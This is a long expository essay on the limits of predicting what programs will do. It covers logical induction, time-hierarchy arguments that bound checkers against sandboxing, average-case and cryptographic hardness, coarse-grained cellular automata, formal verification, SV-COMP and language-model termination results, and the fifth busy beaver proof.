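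For example, suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit, waiting for earlier bets to pay out before making new ones. It would pay $1 on about one share in ten, so it would gain 10 cents per share on average, and its profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move away from 20 cents. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, the prices settle at 10 cents.

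Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists and that an algorithm can compute its prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which that trader can't profit. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of all efficient traders to a single "supertrader", then searches for prices at which the supertrader can't profit.

Logical induction answers the objection about omniscience by weakening the laws of probability. A logical inductor has to obey them fully only in the limit of unlimited time. Before that, it learns patterns. For example, if exactly one of three claims is true in each of a long series of triples, its probabilities for each triple come to add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which claim is true. A bookmaker who knows a particular fact can still win a bet, but no efficient bookmaker can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited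 one.

### What a logical inductor learns about halting

The paper includes three theorems about halting. Each concerns a list of programs, one for each day, that an efficient algorithm can write out.

- If every program on the list halts, the day-n probability that program n halts approaches 1 as n grows.
- If every program on the list runs for ever, and the axioms can prove this about each one, the day-n probability that program n halts approaches 0.
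- If every program on the list runs for ever, whether or not anyone can prove it, then for any computable function f, the day-n probability that program n halts *within f(n) steps* approaches 0.

A logical inductor can learn to predict that programs will halt long before it could finish running them. Suppose that program n runs for 9^(9^n) steps and then stops. Even for n = 3, this is more steps than any computer could ever run. Yet by about day n, the inductor comes to expect that program n will halt, because otherwise a trader who always bought shares in these programs halting would make unlimited profits once the theorem prover proved that they halt.

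The theorem on unprovable cases has a similar explanation. "Program n halts within f(n) steps" is false for every program on the list, and running the program for f(n) steps would show this. So the theorem prover will eventually refute each claim, and a trader who sells shares in the claims will profit. Each claim is quick to write down even when f(n) is enormous, because it can contain the definition of f instead of the number.

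This theorem doesn't cover the probability that such a program *ever* halts. Take a program that searches for a contradiction among the consequences of the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, it will never halt, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability of any claim the axioms can't refute, such as the claim that this program halts, stays above some positive number in the limit. Otherwise a trader could spend 50 cents on a share in the claim when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since nothing ever refutes the claim, each share might still pay $1, so the possible profit would have no limit. A logical inductor therefore becomes nearly certain that the program won't halt within any computable time limit, but never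 becomes certain that it won't halt at all.

In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a principle for claims of the form "every number has this property". The claim that a program never halts has this form, with one instance for each step. Under the principle, a good reasoner's confidence in that claim should approach certainty as it watches the program run for more and more steps. But no computable process can satisfy the principle and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the principle, which seems the right choice for anyone who wants an algorithm.

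Logical inductors also handle programs designed to make their predictions wrong. Suppose that program n computes the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to program n halting, then halts if that probability is below 50% and runs forever otherwise. Any probability near 0% or 100% would therefore be wrong. As n grows, the probability approaches 50%, and it ends up so close that no efficient betting strategy can profit from predicting whether it is above or below 50%. For a predictor that must always give a probability, 50% is the closest equivalent to "don't know".

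### What is missing

These theorems all describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they don't show how large n must be. No general formula could, by the proof of the halting theorem applied to the rate of learning instead of the answer. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any program, a day by which the price of "this program outputs 0" is within 25 cents of its final value. We could then write a program that runs this algorithm on itself, computes the price on the resulting day, and outputs 1 if the price is above 50 cents and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 1, the final price is 0, because the theorem prover will refute the claim, yet the price on that day was above 50 cents. If it outputs 0, the final price is $1, yet the price on that day was at most 50 cents. Either way, the price was at least 50 cents from its final value, so no such algorithm exists.

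A logical inductor's early prices can be anything. If we replace all its prices on day 23 with zeros, or overwrite its prices for the first trillion days, the result is still a logical inductor. Even without such changes, its early prices may be badly inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a possible inductor that on day 17 gives one claim a probability of 1%, but gives a probability of 12% to that claim and another both being true.

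The algorithm also uses computation inefficiently, because it spreads it over every claim in the language and can't concentrate it on the one program that somebody needs to know about. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for a theory of probability that takes account of the effort that thinking takes, and logical induction doesn't provide one. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of how to manage logical uncertainty.

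A sceptic might add that a guarantee about endless lists of claims gives no reason to trust the probability of any single claim. On day 100, two logical inductors can give different probabilities that the same program will halt within a million steps, and neither has broken any rule. Every probability forecast has this problem to some extent, since one rainy day doesn't refute a 10% chance of rain. But we trust a weather forecaster's prediction for tomorrow because we can check a finite record of past ones. The theorems on logical induction don't replace such a record. Anyone who wants to rely on a practical forecaster of programs, whether it uses a market, a prior or something else, will have to score its forecasts on programs whose behaviour they can find out.

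## Time limits and the cost of predicting faster than running

A time budget of T steps makes questions about a program decidable, because we can run the program for T steps and see what it does. Checking Pérez-Acle's rule about the safe takes one run. Checking whether a program publishes the same report after either secret memo takes two, and checking whether it answers each of the first N customers in time takes N. Real systems often set such budgets through timeouts or, on the Ethereum blockchain, through a "gas" limit on the computation each transaction may use.

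The remaining difficulty is time, since nobody can run a program for 10^30 steps, and even an hour is too long for someone who needs the answer in a second. Many programs can be predicted much faster than they run. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time, takes about a trillion steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result at once. But no predictor can find such a shortcut for every program without sometimes abstaining or making mistakes.

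### A program that runs its own predictor

Pérez-Acle proves this by adapting the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s that algorithms can solve more problems if they have more time. Suppose a predictor D takes a program and a number T, and always outputs correctly whether the program is "safe" or "unsafe", meaning that it does or doesn't keep the safe closed for T steps. We write a program d that contains D and T, can reconstruct its own text, and has two steps:

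1. Run D on d itself with budget T, without doing anything visible.
2. If D outputs "safe", open the safe. If D outputs "unsafe", stop.

If D finished early enough for d to complete both steps within the budget, its output would be wrong either way. So D must take so long that the budget runs out while d is still on step 1. The correct output is then "safe", and D can reach it, but only after about T steps. (If someone let d go on past its budget, it would receive that output and open the safe.)

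The "about" allows for the extra steps needed to run D inside another program. If d takes ten steps to run each step of D, D must take at least roughly T/10 steps. The proof therefore doesn't exclude a predictor that is faster than the program by a constant factor. On some kinds of computer, the number of steps d needs could grow faster than D's running time. If it grew as the square of D's running time, the proof would show only that D takes at least about √T steps.

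The result is still strong because d is short. In binary, 10^30 has 100 digits, so a time limit of that size adds only about 100 bits to the program. A predictor that is always right must still take something like 10^30 steps on that program. Its running time therefore can't be limited to a fixed power of the sum of the program's length and the number of digits in T.

Adding a rule to D that recognises d doesn't help, because the new predictor has a d of its own.

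Anyone who has the computing time for T steps can run a submitted program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks any attempt to open the safe. Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, a check of the program's text that is always right can be at most a constant factor faster than the sandbox. The theorem doesn't apply to checks that may abstain, and it doesn't limit how fast a check can be on average.

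Pérez-Acle also wrote a generator that takes any predictor and produces the program that defeats it. He tried it on eight predictors with eight budgets, doubling from 8 steps to 1,024. One predictor ran the program for the whole budget. It was right all eight times, at a cost of T + 1 steps, and it was also right on 40 harmless test cases. The other seven were wrong at every budget:

- two ran the program for part of the budget (T/2 steps and √T steps);
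- one searched the text for the instruction that opens the safe;
- one judged by the program's length;
- two always gave the same answer;
- one flipped a coin.

When the predictor stopped after T/2 steps, the program opened the safe at step T/2 + 3. The programs were only a few hundred characters long, whatever the budget.

These scores follow from the theorem, so the experiment checks the construction but isn't independent evidence. The coin-flipper's score would be unlikely with a fair coin, which would be wrong eight times in a row only once in 256 tries. But Pérez-Acle's experiments are all deterministic, so the program could presumably repeat the same flips.

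### Exponential time and random choices

Pérez-Acle notes that deciding whether a program opens the safe within T steps, with T written in binary, is *complete for exponential time*. This means that any problem some algorithm solves in exponential time can be quickly translated into a question of this kind. We take the algorithm, add an instruction to open the safe if the answer is "yes", and set T to the longest time the algorithm could need. One such problem is determining who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to boards of any size.

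Writing T in binary matters. If we wrote T as T tally marks, running the program for T steps would take about as long as reading the question, so the problem would count as easy.

The correct answer might always have short evidence that can be checked quickly, even if it takes a long time to find. Because the problem is complete, if this were true for both "safe" and "unsafe", every problem solvable in exponential time would have short, quickly checkable solutions, and nobody knows whether that is so.

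The proof also fails for a predictor that makes truly random choices and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. The proof relies on a program that does the opposite of the predictor's answer, but a program without random choices may have to go through every possible sequence of random choices to find the predictor's more likely answer. Nobody has ruled out that such a predictor could be exponentially faster than running the program, though few complexity theorists expect it.

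If the programs may flip coins too, d can run the predictor several times and do the opposite of the majority answer. But if the predictor's answers about d are evenly split, d opens the safe about half the time. It is then neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so the predictor hasn't made a mistake. *A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME* (He, 2025) points out that researchers had assumed a time hierarchy for problems of this kind without a proof, and that the usual arguments don't carry over directly. It proves the hierarchy by a less direct method, so extra time does let coin-flipping algorithms solve more of these problems.

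### Finite memory

A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. With m bits it has at most 2^m configurations, so if it hasn't opened the safe within 2^m steps, it never will. But even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 10^90 configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Pérez-Acle combines this with the theorem on time budgets and summarises the result as "finite does not mean feasible". A predictor that is always right about what programs do within 2^m steps must itself take on the order of 2^m steps on some program only about m bits long.

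The proof supports this slightly less firmly than it seems to. The program that defeats D has a short text, but it runs D, so it needs at least as much memory as D. If D uses more than m bits, so does the program, which is then no longer one of the m-bit programs we wanted to predict. For a predictor that only has to be right about m-bit programs, the proof establishes a limit on memory, which is that the predictor needs at least about m bits, apart from an allowance for the length of its own text. We can nearly match this limit by running the program alongside an m-bit step counter, which takes about 2m bits. Whether some predictor could handle all m-bit programs quickly is an open problem, known as P versus PSPACE. Most researchers think none can.

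### Typical inputs

The program d may be a rare exception, and in Pérez-Acle's experiments with random programs, short tests usually gave the right answer. But for some questions, every always-correct algorithm is slow on nearly all inputs. Michael Rabin proved in 1960 that, for any computable T, there is a function that every machine needs at least T steps to compute on all but finitely many inputs. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997) gives examples that are easier to describe.

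The proof starts with the usual diagonal argument. When an input begins with the description of a machine, the task is to output the opposite of what that machine outputs on the same input within T steps. Any machine that performs this task must take more than T steps on inputs that begin with its own description. But if that description is 1,000 bits long, fewer than one input in 2^1000 begins with it.

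Their better example avoids this weakness. They split an input of n bits into a short string x and a long remainder y, and ask whether x is "slightly random", meaning that no very short program can produce x from y within T steps. In one version, for inputs of about a million bits, x is the first 40 bits and "very short" means up to about five bits. There are fewer than 80 such programs, so for any given y, fewer than 80 of the 2^40 possible strings x can fail the test.

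Suppose that, for some y, a machine could answer this question quickly for more than 80 strings x. We could run it on every possible x for a limited time and print the first one it classifies as slightly random. There must be one, because fewer than 80 strings are not slightly random. But this program is short and fast, and it has produced x from y, which contradicts the machine's answer. So for long enough inputs, the machine can be fast on at most about 80 in every 2^40, which is fewer than one in ten billion.

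An ordinary algorithm can answer the question in slightly more than T steps by trying all the very short programs. If we treat this algorithm as the program to be predicted, we get a single harmless program that no always-correct predictor can greatly outrun on typical inputs. For inputs of a million bits, however, the guaranteed minimum prediction time is T divided by more than a trillion, so the guarantee is informative only when T is extremely large.

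The result also holds only if the predictor never makes a mistake. Almost every string x is slightly random, so a predictor that always outputs "yes" is wrong on fewer than one input in ten billion and takes almost no time. Fortnow and Santhanam's *Hierarchy Theorems for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* gives a result that allows mistakes. For any power n^d, there is a problem that coin-flipping algorithms can solve on average in some larger power of n, but not on average in time n^d.

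The number of mistakes a fast predictor makes also depends on the distribution of its inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a distribution on which the average case is as hard as the worst case. Roughly, it gives more probability to inputs with short descriptions. If a predictor fails on some inputs of length n, "the first input of length n on which this predictor fails" is a short description of one of them, so that input has a substantial probability. The forum discussion *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* makes the same point about predictors that output estimates, but leaves open what happens for distributions that an algorithm can compute or sample from.

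### What cryptography assumes

Cryptography needs problems that are hard to solve even occasionally on random instances. A *one-way function* f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but Bogdanov and Trevisan note that encryption and electronic signatures are impossible without them.

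If one-way functions exist, it is easy to write a program that is hard to predict on typical inputs. Let f be a one-way function. The program takes a value y, tries every x in turn until f(x) = y, and prints that x. It always halts when y is computed by applying f to a random x. Quickly predicting its output would mean reversing f, so every efficient predictor fails on nearly all of these inputs.

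For example, a program could take a number N, try 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a factor, and print the remainder when that factor is divided by 4. If N is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, it has about 2,048 bits, a common size for encryption keys. The program always halts and prints 1 or 3, because both primes are odd. But it would have to try up to about 10^308 possible factors, and there is no known feasible way to predict which of the two numbers it will print.

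The best factoring algorithms can predict this program's output in vastly fewer steps than trying every number, but they still need far too many to be practical. A large enough quantum computer could make the prediction, and the person who chose the two primes already knows the answer. Anyone else can give a calibrated forecast of 50% for each remainder, but nobody knows a feasible way to do noticeably better.

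This example covers one program and one input. Predicting what a program will do on any of its possible inputs raises a further problem, even if each run is short. For example, does any sequence of t choices, such as the bits of an attacker's message, make a program open the safe within t steps? Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a result of Leonid Levin and Russell Impagliazzo about a version of this question. If some efficient algorithm could answer it for most randomly chosen programs, efficient algorithms could also solve most instances of every problem in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), as long as the instances come from a source that can be sampled efficiently. One-way functions would then not exist. *Generic case completeness* (2016) proves a similar result for algorithms that may fail to answer on rare inputs.

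"Most" needs a careful definition, because a slower machine can turn a polynomial average running time into an exponential one. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input except one, on which it takes 2^n. Its average over all 2^n inputs is about n² + 1. On a machine that squares every running time, the average exceeds 2^n, though the algorithm is the same. Levin's definition avoids this problem by letting an algorithm take a long time on some inputs, provided that longer times are correspondingly rarer.

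Bogdanov and Trevisan list as a major open question whether hardness on typical instances can be derived from hardness in the worst case, for which the evidence is better. They also review proofs that some natural methods can't settle it. There has been progress on the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class of problems that includes NP. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in this class is easy on average, then each can be solved on every input in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is somewhat better than trying every possibility. Oliveira (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, shows that fully connecting the two kinds of hardness is equivalent to a claim about estimating the length of the shortest fast program for a given string. The claim is that an efficient method for rough estimates would lead to an efficient method for finer ones.

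### Irreducible systems and coarse descriptions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding the system's state after t steps requires running it for t steps or doing an equally long computation. He based this argument mainly on experiments with *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that all change colour at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

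Some of these rules have exact shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the starting row. Nobody has found such a shortcut for rules such as 110. Rule 110 can simulate any computer, given a suitable starting row, so questions about whether it ever does something are undecidable.

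Irreducibility differs from undecidability because we can always find the state after t steps by running the system. Irreducibility is also harder to define. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld note that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, and that Wolfram allows limited shortcuts in irreducible systems. They adopt a loose definition under which irreducible and undecidable mean the same thing. The theorem on time budgets is a more exact version of Wolfram's idea, but it applies to programs built to defeat a given predictor. Wolfram's claim that simple systems in nature are often irreducible remains a hypothesis.

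Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that irreducibility matters less if we don't need every detail. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and describe each block by one new colour, which discards information. They then look for a simple rule for the new colours that is exactly right for every starting row. If such a rule exists, one step of it predicts N steps of the old rule.

For example, rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replace each group of three cells with one cell, which is black only if all three are black. The new cells follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so wide black regions shrink at a constant speed. A stretch of 300 black cells disappears after 150 steps whatever surrounds it, even though the pattern around it is hard to predict.

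Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right or black and white. They suspect larger blocks would work for these too, but they couldn't search enough possibilities.

The figure of 240 includes some very unhelpful descriptions. One description of rule 110 merges only two of the 64 possible blocks of six cells, so it is almost as detailed as the original. Another uses a block of five cells that can appear in the starting row but rule 110 can never produce. If we colour this block black and every other block white, the whole row is white after one step. This is a correct prediction about an undecidable system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

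Israeli and Goldenfeld have a better example in a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. Albert and Culik left part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their colour in those cases. Grouping the cells in pairs then gives a four-colour description that never changes. It records three kinds of permanent structure and ignores everything else. Other ways of filling the gaps might not have worked.

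Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that systems can be predictable at a large scale even when their details are undecidable. This seems right, but they could look for whichever properties happened to be predictable. Someone who needs to know whether a program will open the safe has a fixed question, and a coarse description helps only if it distinguishes an open safe from a closed one.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

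Sometimes the outcome people care about is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it, even without an exact coarse description. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict each move, but they knew it would try to win and could expect it to beat nearly everyone.

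This expectation includes more than forecasts of individual moves. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in each position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, the forecaster gives the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the forecaster overlooked, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

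A reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't have these two sets of beliefs, because it would work out Deep Blue's moves exactly. A person can, because Deep Blue's record and design are evidence about the result but don't help much in predicting the next move. This difference disappears in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves.

The forecast of a win can be wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a chess problem in which the weaker side had built a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break into. The chess engine Stockfish rated the position as winning for the stronger side because that side had more material, but the game was a draw. Another strong engine, Leela Chess Zero, did no better on such positions.

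A more important limitation is that the argument works only for outcomes that the program's choices are meant to bring about. It gives good reason to expect Deep Blue to win, but almost none to expect it to keep its queen until move 30, because it will give up the queen whenever that helps it win. Someone who knows that a system is good at achieving a goal can predict that it will probably succeed, but not what else it will do on the way.

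### Running a copy

Someone with Deep Blue's program and an equally fast computer can predict each of its moves exactly by running a copy on the same position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this, since it says only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". This doesn't conflict with the theorem on time budgets either, because the copy takes as long as the original. The copy is useful because we can run it earlier. If a program computes for an hour and then either opens a safe or leaves it closed, we can run it in a sandbox today and then decide whether to run it for real tomorrow.

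For the prediction to be exact, the copy needs the same inputs and the same random numbers as the original. A program without random choices can't behave differently in the sandbox unless it receives different input there, such as a different clock time or a failed network request. We can usually supply the same inputs for a calculation, but not for a program that will answer tomorrow's emails, because nobody has those emails yet. We could run the copy on many possible emails, but the number of possible emails doubles with each extra bit of length.

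A predictor that reads the program's text doesn't need to know which emails the program will receive. A proof that the program has no way to open the safe covers every possible email, and may take a second to check even if the program will run for years. On some programs, such a predictor will have to abstain or take as long as a copy of the program would.

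## Choosing programs that can be verified

The theorems about halting and harm apply to predictors that must handle every program. A software developer has the easier task of writing one program that does the job and proving that it behaves as intended. If the proof is too hard, they can change the program and try again.

### Proving that a program stops

Most proofs that a program stops rely on a quantity that gets smaller each time the program goes round a loop and can't get smaller for ever. Turing described this method in a 1949 talk. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example:

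1. Take two whole numbers a and b, neither of them negative.
2. If b is 0, stop and output a.
3. Otherwise, replace a with b, replace b with the remainder of the old a divided by the old b, and go back to step 2.

Starting from 48 and 18, we get 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the output is 6. We can prove that the program always stops by looking at b, which is always a whole number and never negative, because remainders are never negative. It also gets smaller on each pass, because the remainder after dividing by b is less than b. So the loop can't run more times than the starting value of b. This proof covers every possible pair of numbers, and we didn't have to run the program.

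A loop can sometimes be proved to end even when no single number falls on every pass. Suppose x and y are positive whole numbers, and each pass either lowers y by one, or lowers x by one and sets y to a whole number that someone types in. The loop ends when x or y reaches 0. Nobody can say in advance how many passes there will be, because the person can type in a number of any size. But x can fall only finitely many times, and y can fall only finitely many times between one fall in x and the next, so the loop must end.

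Checking a proof like this is mechanical, but finding one can be very hard, and no algorithm can do it for every program that always stops. The best-known example is the Collatz problem. It starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps in total to reach 1. Nobody has found a quantity that always falls, and nobody knows whether the loop ends for every starting number. A builder who needs a loop to stop can avoid rules like this one, or add a counter that counts down from a million and ends the loop at zero. The counter is then the quantity that falls, but the loop may end before it has found an answer.

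### Trading missed proofs for certainty

Proofs about what values a program's variables can take often use *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An analyser computes with descriptions that cover all the values a variable could have, instead of running the program on particular values.

Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 10 and computes y = x². An analyser that keeps a range for each variable finds that y is between 0 and 100. If the program then uses y to pick an entry from a table with entries numbered 0 to 100, the analyser has proved that no input can make the program read outside the table.

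Suppose the program also computes z = x − x, which is always 0. The analyser records only that each x is between 0 and 10, not that both are the same number, so it calculates that z is between 0 − 10 = −10 and 10 − 0 = 10. If the program uses z to pick an entry, the analyser will warn of an error that can't happen.

The analyser's description covers every state the program can reach, but may also include states it cannot reach. A proof that no error can occur is therefore always correct, while a warning may be false. This makes the analyser an abstaining predictor, and like every sound checker it fails to certify some safe programs. A more detailed description, such as one that also records which variables are equal, can often remove a false warning, but it makes the analysis slower.

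Abstract interpretation can also be much faster than running the program. For example, a loop might start with i = 0 and add 1 as long as i is less than a trillion. The analyser computes the range of i as 0, then 0–1, then 0–2, and after a few rounds it jumps to "0 or more". The loop's body runs only when i is less than a trillion, so the analyser finds in a handful of steps that i is between 0 and a trillion minus one inside the body.

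In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, was free of errors such as division by zero. The analysis took less than an hour and a half. Astrée gave no false warnings, partly because its developers had designed it for this type of program.

### Programs that come with guarantees

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier first follows the possible paths through the program, tracking the range of values each variable can take. It accepts the program only if every path ends and uses only permitted memory. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but rejects the program if it has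 not finished checking after processing a million instructions. The author of a harmless program that the verifier rejects has to rewrite it in a form the verifier can follow.

The verifier is itself a complicated program and has had bugs. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used a mistake in its calculation of ranges to take full control of a Linux machine.

The developers of seL4, another operating-system kernel, verified the kernel itself. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C do only what a precise specification allows. It follows that every request to the kernel finishes. The team checked the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long, with a program called Isabelle. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Klein's team chose a small kernel and avoided features of C that would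 have made the proof harder. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

A third approach is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in 1996. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof with a small checker. The proof is the kind of certificate that Pérez-Acle's rulebooks require. Necula and Lee tried this on network filters written in machine code. Checking each proof took a few thousandths of a second, and the filters then ran at full speed with no further checks. The recipient needn't trust the supplier, or know whether the supplier is a person or an AI system, because a faulty proof will fail the check.

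### Automatic verifiers in competition

In these cases the builders could adapt the program to the proof, whereas the annual competition SV-COMP tests how well automatic verifiers do on programs that other people have written. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the latest results. The termination category had 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always stop and 800 can run for ever. Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of computing time per program.

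| Verifier | Score (maximum 3,734) | Solved | Right, but evidence not confirmed | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

The three best verifiers made one mistake between them, when PROTON reported that a program which always stops could run for ever. Their main weakness is that they often give no answer.

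These figures should be treated with some caution. An answer of "can run for ever" earned points only if an independent tool confirmed the evidence for it, but "always stops" needed no such confirmation. The tasks are also public, so teams can test and repair their verifiers on them before the final run.

Results also depend heavily on where the programs come from. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) lists a separate set of 215 programs from Linux device drivers, most of which can run forever. UAutomizer scored 201 out of 257 points on these, while PROTON, the overall winner, scored 37. On programs that manage memory in complicated ways, PROTON scored 352 out of 390 and UAutomizer scored 168.

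### Language models as predictors

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. Each model had to decide whether a program always stops and, if not, give a graph describing an endless run as evidence.

SV-COMP gives 2 points for a correct "always stops" and takes away 32 for a wrong one. A correct "can run for ever" with valid evidence gets 1 point, and a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores 0. On average, a verifier therefore gains points by answering only if its chance of being right is above 16 in 17, or about 94%.

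Language models are erring predictors, and their answers can vary between attempts. Sultan and colleagues made them closer to abstaining predictors by taking ten answers from a model for each program and recording "unknown" unless all ten agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the 2025 competition, behind PROTON. The ten answers differed on 3% of programs for GPT-5 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

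The weaker models gained much more from the vote. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 225 with single answers. With the vote it scored 2,895, but it answered "unknown" for 23% of programs. GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, went from −5,145 to 546. Ten matching answers don't prove that the answer is correct, though, because a model may make the same mistake every time.

The models were much worse at giving evidence. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run for ever, the checker accepted its evidence only 41% of the time, and the other models did no better. Most of the rejected evidence had the right format but didn't describe a possible endless run.

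A simpler kind of evidence seems to help on short programs. Sultan and colleagues asked for a condition on the inputs under which the program never stops, such as "x is negative and y is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition in 87% of attempts, compared with a valid graph in 80%. On 40 programs involving products and squares, its conditions were right in 77% of attempts.

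All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were mostly on programs that run several threads at once. The tasks and their answers were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference. They haven't yet tested programs written to mislead a model. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

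### All the machines with five states

The competition uses a selection of programs, whereas the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, covers every program of a given size, including those that nobody would choose to write. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a tape filled with 0s. As with BB(n), which measures program size in bits, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n.

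Alfonseca and colleagues used five-state machines to illustrate how hard it is to predict programs, since nobody had settled the behaviour of some of them by 2021. Mathematicians had known since 1983 that S(4), the most steps a four-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape, is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but another might have run longer before halting. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

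An online collaboration proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*).

The proof first reduces the number of machines to check. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine. The proof starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing instruction, and then tries each way of filling in that instruction. If the first instruction makes the machine move right for ever, the other nine instructions don't matter, so this one case covers 794 billion tables. This method, along with treating machines that differ only in the names of their states as one machine, left 181,385,789 machines.

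The collaboration then wrote *deciders*, which are abstaining predictors that answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Machines that halt were easy to handle, because they all halt within 47,176,870 steps and a computer can run them for that long. Simple loops are also easy to recognise. For the rest, nearly all the deciders use a form of abstract interpretation. They look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting ones, and that the machine can never leave.

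For example, take a machine that writes a 1 and moves right whenever it reads a 0, and can halt only when it reads a 1. The set could contain every configuration in which the machine's current square and all squares to its right hold a 0. The starting configuration is in this set. Each step moves the machine one square to the right, and that square and all those beyond it still hold a 0. So the machine never reads a 1 and never halts, even though it never returns to an earlier configuration.

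One technique of this type settled more than 99.87% of the machines, excluding those that simply loop. It came from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003. The program had about 6,000 lines of undocumented code and left 43 machines unsettled. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes other deciders that the final proof didn't need.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to prove individually that each one never halts. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step.

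In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof of the whole result in Rocq, then called Coq. The proof includes the deciders and shows that they are correct, and Rocq itself runs them on all 181 million machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic therefore needs to trust Rocq and read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. Brady's proof for four states was much harder to check, because he examined the last machines on long printouts and concluded "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop.

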